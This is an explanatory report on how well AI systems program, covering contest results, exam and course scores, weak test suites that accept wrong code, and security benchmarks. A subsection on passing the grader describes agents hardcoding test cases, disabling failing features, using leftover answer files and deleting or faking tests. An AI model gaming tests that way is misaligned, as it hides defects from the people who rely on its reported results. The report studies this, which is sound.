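OpenAI's results at the International Olympiad in Informatics improved sharply from 2024 to 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the company's 2024 system placed in the 49th percentile, narrowly missing a bronze medal. Its 2025 system reached gold-medal level, behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

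At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system had the same five-hour limit as the students and received the problems in the same PDF, and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions. OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models and said it had not trained any of them for the contest.

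The number of wrong submissions may matter more than the perfect score in judging whether models can replace programmers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. On ICPC's scoreboard, the winning human team got 4 of its 11 solved problems right on the first submission, and the runner-up, the University of Tokyo, got 9 of its 10. OpenAI's system was therefore at least as dependable on first submissions as very good human teams, while AlphaCode was not. Unlike GenCorrect, OpenAI's system relied little on feedback from the judge for this result.

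Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think achieved a gold-level result at the same contest. It solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved. Several copies of the model wrote, tested and refined programs in parallel.

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, won the ten-hour AtCoder heuristic final in 2025, narrowly beating an OpenAI system, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The system led for most of the contest and finished second.

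In December 2025, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI became the first AI to win an AtCoder heuristic contest, an ordinary one with 804 human participants. In four hours, the agent made 4,773 calls to two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, still thought human judgement was more accurate and attributed the win largely to the overwhelming number of things the agent tried. The agent's record over many contests was less impressive. Sakana AI calculated a rating for it that would have placed it 66th among active users.

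### Contests in 2026

OpenAI's systems won both AtCoder finals in July 2026. In the heuristic division, the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed afterwards that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the judge determined the final ranking by running each contestant's last valid submission on new inputs. This prevents anyone from winning with a program that only suits the inputs scored during the two days of the contest.

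In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. The Decoder describes problems D and E as unusually difficult and reports that no human solved C or E. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each. A score of 4,300 therefore requires solving A, B and either D or E. Since no human solved E, the top human must have solved D, which held up OpenAI's system for about three hours.

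The system failed several times on both problems D and E before solving them. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation. It had no internet access. Minaiev said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years, which gives little reason to doubt the scores because AtCoder's judge produced them and human competitors followed the system's attempts in public. A more serious concern is that companies choose which contests to enter and which results to announce, so the published record may look better than a full one would. The contrast between Sakana AI's win and its agent's overall rating suggests this.

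A month later, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC on the problems of IOI 2026 during the competition, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 points out of 600. The threshold for gold was 361.12, and the best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The system followed the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet use, but it was not an official entrant and the IOI did not supervise the run.

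Ficek and colleagues built this system for the contest, using the previous year's IOI to decide how to train and run it. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. To produce that many in time, the researchers compressed the model, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-program score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%. The model wrote its own test inputs and a scoring script, which the software used to choose the ten best programs. Accepting lower accuracy to generate more programs makes sense only if the good ones can be reliably picked out afterwards.

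The margin over the best human was 37 points, but it might not hold every time. After the competition, Ficek and colleagues ran their standard five-round procedure five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the weakest run would have finished just behind Xu. All five runs scored far above the gold threshold.

The contest rules also placed no limit on the system's hardware. The live run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips, and Ficek and colleagues say readers should not treat it as a comparison with equal resources. An employer has no particular reason to insist on equal resources but would care about the cost, and hundreds of advanced chips is a lot of hardware for six short programs.

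In an informal test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each took about a quarter of an hour to solve a new Codeforces problem that only one of 519 human contestants had solved, according to *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题* (2026) on the Chinese site 网易 (NetEase). The testers checked the programs on their own computer, not with the official judge.

By late 2026, AI systems could replace even the best human contestants in almost any programming contest. The remaining doubts are about cost and the exact size of their lead.

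### Why contest tasks are easier to grade than ordinary work

Somebody has solved every standard contest problem before the contest begins, because the organisers need a correct solution to produce the expected outputs and set the time limit. Contestants therefore know that an answer exists, and they can infer something about it from the limits. In the example with the closest pair of numbers, a list of 200,000 rules out comparing all the pairs, which suggests sorting. A programmer who receives a request from a customer may have to find out whether it is possible at all, and gets no hint about the method.

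Dębiak describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as needing a great deal of thought but being relatively easy to code. In work on an existing product, the method may be obvious, and the effort often goes into finding the right place in a large body of code and making sure that nothing else breaks. A contest program starts from an empty file and isn't used after it is scored, so nobody has to read or extend it.

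Contests also have a judge that returns a verdict quickly and lets contestants try again after a mistake. Both reinforcement learning and GenCorrect depend on this. Even contest problems do not always have suitable tests. Of 22,000 problems, Ficek and colleagues identified 4,000 with tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, then removed those that took too long to run, leaving 3,219. Most requests at work come with no such tests, and Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

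Heuristic contests are somewhat closer to industrial work because they have no known best answer and reward steady improvement over hours or days. Sakana AI found in 2025 that its agent did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones. The agent also sometimes failed to fix bugs or kept working on parts of the program that hardly affected the score. OpenAI's win in a two-day contest in 2026 suggests that AI systems are getting better at longer contests. But even these contests supply a formula for scoring every program. In the delivery problem, the contestant only has to shorten the route. A real delivery company would first have to decide how much a shorter route matters compared with late parcels or drivers' working hours, and might change its mind after seeing the first results.

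Some ordinary programming resembles a contest. For example, a team may need a faster version of a slow but correct program. The existing program defines the right answer for any input, so a computer can check the new version against it on thousands of cases. For a job like this, the contest results are good evidence that an AI system could do the work as well as a very strong programmer.

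## Results on programming courses and exams

Coursework compares AI systems with ordinary students, while contests compare them with some of the world's best programmers. Coursework also covers a wider range of work, from multiple-choice questions to term-long projects. By 2026, free chatbots scored above the class average on an introductory exam. Long projects were much harder, and the best agent in one 2026 benchmark completed only a quarter of them.

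### Codex and GPT-4 on a first-year exam

In September 2021, James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex all the questions from two introductory Python exams and compared its marks with those of 71 students who had taken both. The questions ranged from simple calculations, such as adding up simulated dice rolls, to tasks with more data handling, such as finding every key in a dictionary that has the highest value and listing those keys in order. The researchers used the same tests and penalties for wrong submissions as in the real exams. They corrected trivial formatting errors, such as a missing comma, because a student using Codex would do the same.

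Codex scored about 78% on each exam, which placed it 17th among the 71 students, according to the researchers' later article, *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*. Before any retries, it answered only 43.5% of the 23 questions correctly, according to Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* Much of its score therefore probably came from retries.

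Finnie-Ansley and colleagues also gave Codex seven wordings of a standard exercise on averaging the valid values in a collection, 50 times each. The programs scored close to 50% on average on the test cases and did badly when there were no valid values to average.

A working group repeated the study in July 2023 with GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It scored 99.5% and 94.4% on the exams, and only three of the 71 students did better overall. It also solved every version of the averaging exercise, apart from trivial formatting errors. Another follow-up study found that models did quite well on exam questions from a second programming course.

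### Passing a whole course

Savelka and colleagues collected 599 exercises from three Python courses. Two used only multiple-choice questions and required at least 70% on each of five tests. In the third, most of the marks came from eight projects that could each take a student several days. An automatic grader scored the projects and returned feedback. The researchers passed this feedback to the model until it earned full marks or submitted the same program twice in a row.

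GPT-3.5, the model in their first study, failed all three courses. Feedback raised its project score from 53.6% to 66.4%, but the feedback helped mainly when it identified the problem directly, such as by stating that a page count should be a whole number and not text. GPT-3.5 did worse when it had to work out the problem from a wrong output. In one task, its program was supposed to extract area codes from phone numbers but started one character too early. After seeing which codes were wrong and which were missing, GPT-3.5 changed the program to take the first three characters, which moved the starting point even earlier.

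Three months later, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4. It passed both multiple-choice courses, with 85.0% and 89.6% on their tests. On the projects, it scored 71.7% at first and 83.4% after feedback. They concluded that this would almost certainly be enough to pass the third course if there were no minimum mark for each project.

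Their first study, however, required at least 70% in each unit, which combined a project with a test. GPT-4's scores work out at about 58% for the software development unit and 67% for the data analysis unit, so it would have failed the course despite an average of about 83%. The software development score was low partly because the researchers skipped two tasks, worth 24 points, that required moving files or using the command line. With those points GPT-4 would have passed the unit, and a present-day agent has the tools to attempt those tasks.

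### A Java course in 2026

Unlike these two studies, *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) compared the models with students, in a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Lepp and Kaimre chose the five chatbots that the course's students used most, four of them in their free versions. Each chatbot received the original Estonian text of the assessments with no extra instructions, and the course instructor marked its first answer by the same criteria as students' work.

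The course has two programming tests, in which students have 105 minutes to write a complete program with several classes. They may compile and debug the program before submitting it, and one that doesn't compile gets zero. The final exam lasts an hour and consists mostly of short questions about code, which students have to answer without running any code. The chatbots' test scores below are averages over three versions of each test.

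| | Test 1 (out of 16) | Test 2 (out of 16) | Exam (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Student average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
| Student median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |

The two low scores in the table each come from a single program that did not compile. Copilot made a mistake with quotation marks, and Claude left out an import statement. Of the 30 programs the chatbots wrote for the tests, 18 received full marks, ten received 15 or 15.75 points, and these two received zero. With the errors fixed, they would have earned 15 and 16 points. A student or an agent would have found both errors by compiling the programs. For this kind of task, the chatbots' remaining unreliability seems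 to come largely from submitting code that nobody has run.

The chatbots did less well against students than the averages suggest. On the first test, the median student scored 15.7, almost the same as the chatbots whose programs all compiled. The student average was lower because some students did badly. On the exam, all five chatbots beat the student average, but none reached the top tenth of the class.

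ChatGPT's exam score rose from 23.82 in 2025, in the bottom quarter of students, to above the top-quartile mark in 2026. Lepp and Kaimre chose the chatbots for their popularity with students, so their results probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

### Projects that take weeks or months

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Joanna Szych and Anne Schwerk gave three models from 2025 an entire assignment from a course on data structures and algorithms. The assignment was to write a program that compares the DNA of different species, builds an evolutionary tree from the similarity scores, and sorts the species into groups. The models received a fixed series of 14 prompts and no starter code, and they could not run their programs. When an error stopped a program from running, Szych and Schwerk fixed it if the error message made the solution obvious. They then ran seven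 tests, including some on intermediate results so that one early mistake would not hide everything that worked.

| Model | Ran without repairs | Tests passed in three attempts (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 of 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0 of 3 | 3, 2, 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 3 | 2, 0, 3 |

Every program failed the same two of the seven tests. Unclear prompts, which a student could have asked the lecturer to clarify, may be part of the reason. One prompt required a similarity score for "each pair of species", and some programs also compared each species with itself, which the test did not allow. Another required distances in the tree without explaining how to calculate them.

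Szych and Schwerk also asked ten developers to review one program from each model and say which they would choose to work with. Six picked Claude's program and four picked DeepSeek's, although Claude's had passed only two tests and DeepSeek's five. Nobody chose GPT-4.1's, which reviewers criticised for poor comments, a chaotic structure and settings written directly into the code. With ten volunteers and one program per model, this is weak evidence about the models themselves, but it does show that code can be pleasant to read and still do most of the job wrong.

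Agents that can run their own code have a better chance with long projects. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 112 large tasks, 57 of which were university programming projects meant to take students at least two and a half months. The rest came from open-source software and published research. Each task is divided into units that build on one another, and the tests for finished units still apply while the agent works on later ones. The agents could read the tests, and the task descriptions included any names and output formats the tests relied on, so unclear instructions are less likely to explain failures than in Szych and Schwerk's experiment.

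The best combination was Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with an outer program that restarted it on unfinished work. It completed 25% of the tasks and passed 53% of the tests. Without the restarts, it completed 17% of the tasks. These figures cover all 112 tasks, of which 57 were university projects. Even if all 28 completed tasks were university projects, the agent would have finished fewer than half of those projects.

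A course that gave partial marks might pass a student whose project met 53% of its tests, but a customer would probably not accept the program. Scores rose quickly from one model to the next. With the same restarts, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 8% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 13% and GPT-5.5 21%, so the 25% figure is likely to be out of date soon, if it is not already. There is no figure for how many students complete these projects in full.

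### What still costs marks

Early models lost many marks on exact output formats. Codex struggled to print shapes made of characters when it had to infer the rules from examples. GPT-4 could not fix a missing space in a printed table even after the grader pointed it out. It also failed to shorten a line of 81 characters to meet a limit of 79, although it had met a looser limit of 100. Such errors were less prominent at Tartu in 2026, where the chatbots more often overlooked a requirement of the task. For example, ChatGPT and DeepSeek repeatedly failed to specify the file encoding, and ChatGPT made methods public when the task required them to be private.

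Models may also depart from what a course has taught, but this seems to lose marks mainly when the question states the restriction. Codex lost marks when a question banned a language feature, because it often used the feature anyway. The Tartu chatbots used several techniques that the course had not covered, but they lost no marks for this because the tasks did not forbid it.

The hardest questions on the Tartu exam for the chatbots showed a piece of code and asked which of several images it would produce. The chatbots could often describe the right image but could not pick it out of the screenshot. These were the only exam questions on which any chatbot scored zero.

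The chatbots also struggled with questions that had several correct answers. When the exam asked for every word that could fill a gap in a program, they often gave only one. This matters less for writing software, where one working solution is usually enough.

### What a mark shows about understanding

Examiners cannot test everything in a course, so they assume that a student who does a few tasks well could do similar ones. This assumption is less safe for a model. The first Tartu programming test required a Java interface, which is a list of methods that a class must provide if it declares that it implements the interface. The chatbots' programs earned nearly full marks whenever they compiled. But in the exam, four of the five chatbots wrongly claimed that a class must implement an interface if it merely has a method with the same name, and all five wrongly claimed that interfaces cannot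 contain constants.

An examiner would suspect a student who gave these answers of having copied the program. A model's high mark for writing programs is therefore poor evidence of how well it will answer questions about those programs. This might not matter to an employer who wants only a working program, but it matters more if the model also has to advise colleagues or explain why a design is wrong.

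When a student hands in a model's work, the mark measures the model's ability. In Lepp and Kaimre's survey, 87.8% of the students who responded had used an AI assistant at least once in the course. They did not necessarily learn less as a result. Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom could use Codex while learning Python. Those with access did no worse than the others on tests taken without it a week later. However, Austin Henley, summarising research on how these beginners used Codex, notes that some submitted its code without testing it and that they rarely experimented with the code to understand it.

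*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) reports on an introductory course that taught students to program with language models. On the final exam, the students did about as well as earlier students in other countries who had learned without the models, and 11% better on a question that asked them to explain code in plain English. Because the comparison uses past averages from other courses, it can't show that the teaching method caused the difference. Both results suggest that students can learn while using these tools, but marks earned with a model's help don't show that they have learned.

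Savelka and colleagues suggest that teachers use more code reviews, pair programming and oral exams, in which students must show their understanding on the spot. They did not test models on any of these. Asking for written explanations is unlikely to be enough, because the chatbots in the Tartu study generally explained their correct answers well.

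## Whether code that passes its tests is correct and secure

Most scores for code-generation models come from running tests, which can accept wrong programs and seldom check security. Researchers who re-examined changes to real projects that a popular benchmark had accepted judged about a tenth to a fifth of them wrong. In a 2026 security benchmark, most of the leading agents produced working code on about 90% of tasks, but none produced code that was both working and secure on more than about 25% of them.

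### Why passing tests does not prove correctness

A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a typical test suite tries a few dozen at most. Passing those tests is evidence about the untested inputs only if the program handles them in the same way as the tested ones.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that does not keep its elements in order. The standard version of Python orders the numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out sorted. The function passed because HumanEval's tests used numbers like these, but when the shared elements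 are 1, 6 and 8, it returns 8 first.

A test also needs the right expected output, which usually comes from a reference solution. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests used such a date, but a test that did, and took its expected output from this solution, would have failed every correct program.

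### How wrong verdicts change a score

Suppose a share p of a model's programs is truly correct. The grader fails a share r of the correct programs (the false rejection rate) and passes a share a of the wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). Then:

measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If 30% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass all of those and 30% of the wrong ones, the measured score is 30% + 70% × 30% = 51%. That score is 21 percentage points too high, and 41% of the passing programs are wrong.

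Many studies use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which differs from the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose 30% of all programs are correct and every correct program passes. If 30% of the passing programs were wrong, the measured score would be about 43%, whereas if 30% of the wrong programs passed, it would be 51%.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A model that never writes a correct program, but whose wrong programs each have a 1% chance of passing, would have a pass@100 of 63%. For very good models, false rejections can matter more than false acceptances. If 95% of a model's programs are correct, a false acceptance rate of 30% adds only 1.5 points to its score, while a false rejection rate of 5% removes almost 5.

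The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With p = 80%, r = 10% and a = 40%, the measured score is 80%, although the grader grades 16% of the programs incorrectly. Something close to this happened in *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 185 Python tasks. One of the researchers tried to break the tests and reference solutions that another had written. In the first batch of 138 tasks, the reviewer showed that 59 test suites accepted a wrong program and 28 required behaviour the task description did not mention.

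After repairing the tasks, Siddeeq and colleagues regraded 1,890 programs that models had already written. The results changed for 170 programs, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models doubled from 11.9 to 23.7 points. A benchmark can therefore give an accurate average and still be a poor guide to which model to use.

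### Wrong programs accepted on short tasks

Li and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass their tests when they built the data for AlphaCode. From each dataset, they picked 50 problems that a mid-sized model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
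| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% |

With samples of 50, these figures could easily be off by ten points. They also come from models that made many attempts per problem, from 200 on HumanEval to a million on CodeContests, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. The improvement in the last row is still too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues created new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number or swapping characters, and kept a test only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output. They also dropped problems with too few tests. Even with these changes, 46% of the accepted programs were wrong or too slow for a contest.

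Liu and colleagues did something similar for HumanEval with a system called EvalPlus. ChatGPT read each reference solution and wrote about 30 difficult inputs. Software then varied these inputs to produce roughly a thousand more, and compared the output of each model's program with that of a corrected reference solution. For about half the tasks, the researchers also specified which inputs were valid, so that a program would not fail on an input it was never meant to handle. The average number of tests per problem rose to 764.

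The scores below are for one program per problem. The last column can be calculated from the other two if the larger test suite is always right.

| Model | Original tests | With added tests | Share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 7% |
| Code Llama (34B) | 51.8% | 42.7% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 51% |

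The false acceptance rate rises with the strength of the model, so it evidently isn't a fixed property of a set of tests. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs often crash or fail on the first input, while a strong model's mistakes tend to involve unusual cases that a short test suite leaves out. A rate measured on one model may therefore be too low for a better one. The added tests also moved two open models ahead of ChatGPT, though neither had scored higher than it on the original tests.

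Good tests can keep false acceptance low. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports on 216 repaired programs that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. When the researchers submitted them to the official judge of LeetCode, an interview-practice site, it rejected only four. They suggest debugging is a favourable case because the model starts from a nearly correct program and has fewer chances to introduce an error. The same paper cites a false-acceptance rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent contest problems. Contest organisers write tests to catch wrong solutions, which is another reason to trust results from official contest judges more than most benchmark scores.

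### Wrong changes accepted in real projects

SWE-bench Verified relies on project tests, which developers write to check their own changes and guard against later breakage. Developers have no reason to anticipate every wrong way of making the same change.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three agents' changes that the benchmark had accepted. They found that the benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had edited in the original fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted changes failed.

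Wang and colleagues used a language model to write tests that would pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted changes. A difference doesn't always mean the change is wrong, because a request often leaves details open. They studied 77 of these cases by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all the accepted changes were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points.

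One of the wrong changes was to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With a certain setting switched off, creating an ordinary point wrongly produced an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check that caused the error. The agent made the library skip the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates.

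Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher figure with stronger tests. They had language models write tests for the parts of the code that each change affected, and then write deliberately wrong changes that still passed. They then added tests to catch those changes. Of 11,041 accepted changes from the 30 highest-ranked agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. If the new verdicts are right, the original tests had accepted 44% of that agent's wrong changes. *UTBoost* (2025) had found only 169 wrongly accepted changes in the same benchmark, but Yu and colleagues note that UTBoost strengthened the tests for just 10 of the 500 tasks.

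Some of the 2,184 rejections are probably debatable. In one task, agents had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The developers' version converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted changes skip this step and fail if the password is configured as a number. The summary of the request that Yu and colleagues print does not mention such passwords, and a reviewer might consider the missing conversion a minor oversight.

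Tests derived from one fix may reject a different fix that is equally good. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct changes used different code from the developers' own. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that were too specific, but relied on language models to identify them. Wang and colleagues counted only the cases they were certain about. The true error rate among accepted changes may well lie between their 11% and Yu and colleagues' 20%, though the two studies covered different agents. OpenAI has since audited the benchmark too.

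### What makes a set of tests good at finding errors

A common way to judge tests is coverage, the share of the code that they run. High coverage is not enough, as a function that sets a ticket price can show:

```python
def price(age):
    if age < 18: return 5
    return 10
```

Mutation testing checks how well tests detect errors. It makes a small deliberate error in the program and runs the tests again. The altered program is called a mutant. Suppose a program charges 5 for anyone under 18 and 10 for everyone else, and has two tests, one for age 10 and one for age 40. Together they run every line. If a mutant replaces `<` with `<=`, it charges an 18-year-old 5 instead of 10, but both tests still pass. A third test for age 18 would catch the error. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test catches.

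The full test suites in CodeAssay run nearly all the code but catch only 82.6% of 4,008 mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate change. The hidden tests, which decide the grade, catch 74.8%. Some uncaught mutants may behave the same as the original program, so the real detection rates are probably somewhat higher. The results still suggest that even a carefully audited benchmark can let wrong programs pass.

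A small, well-chosen set of tests can catch almost as many wrong programs as a much larger one. Liu and colleagues selected small groups of tests from EvalPlus in several ways. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on tests selected to preserve coverage, 82.9% on tests selected to catch mutants (programs with artificial bugs), and 78.7% on tests that had caught other models' wrong programs. Lower scores mean the tests caught more errors, so models' real mistakes were a better guide for choosing tests than artificial ones. Combining all three methods gave a score of 78.0% with about 16 tests per problem, close to the 76.2% from the full set of 764.

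In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models write both the code and the tests. Five models produced 233,300 programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. Most of the faults were easy to find. The researchers removed those and kept only the hardest fault for each model and task, which left 6,066. They then built test suites from tests written by a model, adding tests until they reached the highest available coverage or mutation score.

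These suites triggered about a third of the remaining faults, meaning that at least one test made the faulty program give a different output from the correct one, but they detected only 1% to 2%. In the other triggered cases, the tests ran the faulty code on a revealing input and then accepted the wrong output. This can easily happen when a model writes tests by reading the program. If the ticket function mistakenly used `<=`, the model might write a test that requires a price of 5 at age 18. Detection improved by around 6.6 percentage points on average when the model worked from the task description without seeing the code.

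The 1% to 2% figure applies only to faults selected for being hard to find, and the study used small or inexpensive models. But the cause would apply to stronger models too. When an agent's code passes all the tests the agent wrote, the code and tests agree with each other, but both may rest on the same misunderstanding.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well tests written by agents judge changes to real projects, using 82,579 proposed changes for 619 tasks. The best system wrote tests that failed before the reference fix and passed after it on 59.3% of the tasks. Its tests also met the benchmark's standards for accepting correct changes and rejecting incorrect ones on only 9.2% of the tasks. This matters for replacement because a programmer who works alone has to judge whether a change is finished.

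### Passing the grader without solving the task

Models sometimes pass grading without doing the task as intended. An agent might disable the feature that crashes, write code that handles only the known test case, or find the answer in files that the benchmark's designers forgot to remove. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that such a pass is worse than a failure if someone relies on it, because it hides the remaining problem. Such passes can also affect later models, since developers increasingly train on attempts that passed.

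Outright manipulation of tests seems uncommon in the available counts. *TensorBench* (2026) lets agents add to a project's tests, so they could write meaningless tests or delete failing ones. Language models that reviewed the agents' work found such behaviour in at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents. The paper treats the pass rates of agents that did this more often as upper bounds.

Superficial repairs are a more ordinary problem and need not involve any attempt to mislead. *PatchBench* (2026) asks agents to fix security flaws, then tests their fixes with harmless inputs and attacks related to the original one. It examines 81 changes by GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original attack but failed these wider tests. In 41 of them, the agent had added an incomplete check near where the program crashed instead of fixing the cause.

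### Code that works but is not secure

Security is part of correctness, but functional tests rarely cover it. They check that a program handles normal input correctly, while an attacker looks for input that makes it misbehave. For example, a program that unpacks uploaded archives may handle every normal archive correctly and still let a specially prepared one write files outside the program's folder.

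In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in *Asleep at the Keyboard*. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), roughly 40% of its completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable, and later user studies of programmers with AI assistants partly disagreed with one another. Copilot completed short pieces of code at the time, so the 40% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

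Newer benchmarks test larger pieces of work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which a model builds the server side of a web application, and its security is tested with experts' attacks. SusVibes has 186 tasks for agents, based on past security fixes in Python projects, with separate tests for function and security. On a third benchmark, SecureVibeBench, the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of 105 tasks in C and C++, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

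Wu and colleagues' own benchmark is the broadest of these. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and made three tasks from each, 450 in total, by removing single functions, whole files or a larger part of the project around the flaw. The agent receives a description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether a real attack succeeds against it. To make sure the two sets of tests measured different things, the researchers confirmed that the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests.

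Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that worked and was secure on 25.1% of the tasks. The other five models ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four models, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
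| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

Without the reminder, about 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were vulnerable. The reminder made code from three of the four models much more secure with almost no loss of function, so part of the problem is that the models can write safer code but don't unless prompted. Siddeeq and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a similar instruction in CodeAssay, but they counted warnings from code-scanning tools on short tasks, which is a much weaker test of security than attacking the programs.

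Functional tests can miss security vulnerabilities. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives containing files in YAML, a common text format for settings and data. It compiled its code and ran 33 checks of its own. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the model had used the library's default way of reading YAML, which lets a file's contents determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safer option from the same library and passed all the tests.

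The models did best on memory safety, where about 34% of attempts were both working and secure. Memory safety usually depends on a check close to the code it protects, such as checking that an index is within range. On tasks about information exposure, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. To protect information, a programmer has to know which data each user may see. The task descriptions did not include this, and the agents had no way to ask for it, as a careful person might have.

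These percentages do not apply to ordinary code, because every task comes from a place where somebody had already made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. The results also don't show that agents are worse than people, since a human programmer wrote the original vulnerable code in each project. A fair comparison would need programmers to do the same tasks without knowing what the benchmark measures.

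Models may also have an unusual disadvantage here. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the flaw. The original developers made the same mistakes, but an employer who relied on passing tests to accept work on tasks like these would still get mostly code with a known kind of vulnerability.

### Machine-checked proof

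Tests check only some inputs, while formal verification can cover all the inputs a program is permitted to receive. Somebody first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and a computer checks the proof. If the checker and the compiler are sound, the program will meet its specification even on permitted inputs that nobody tested.

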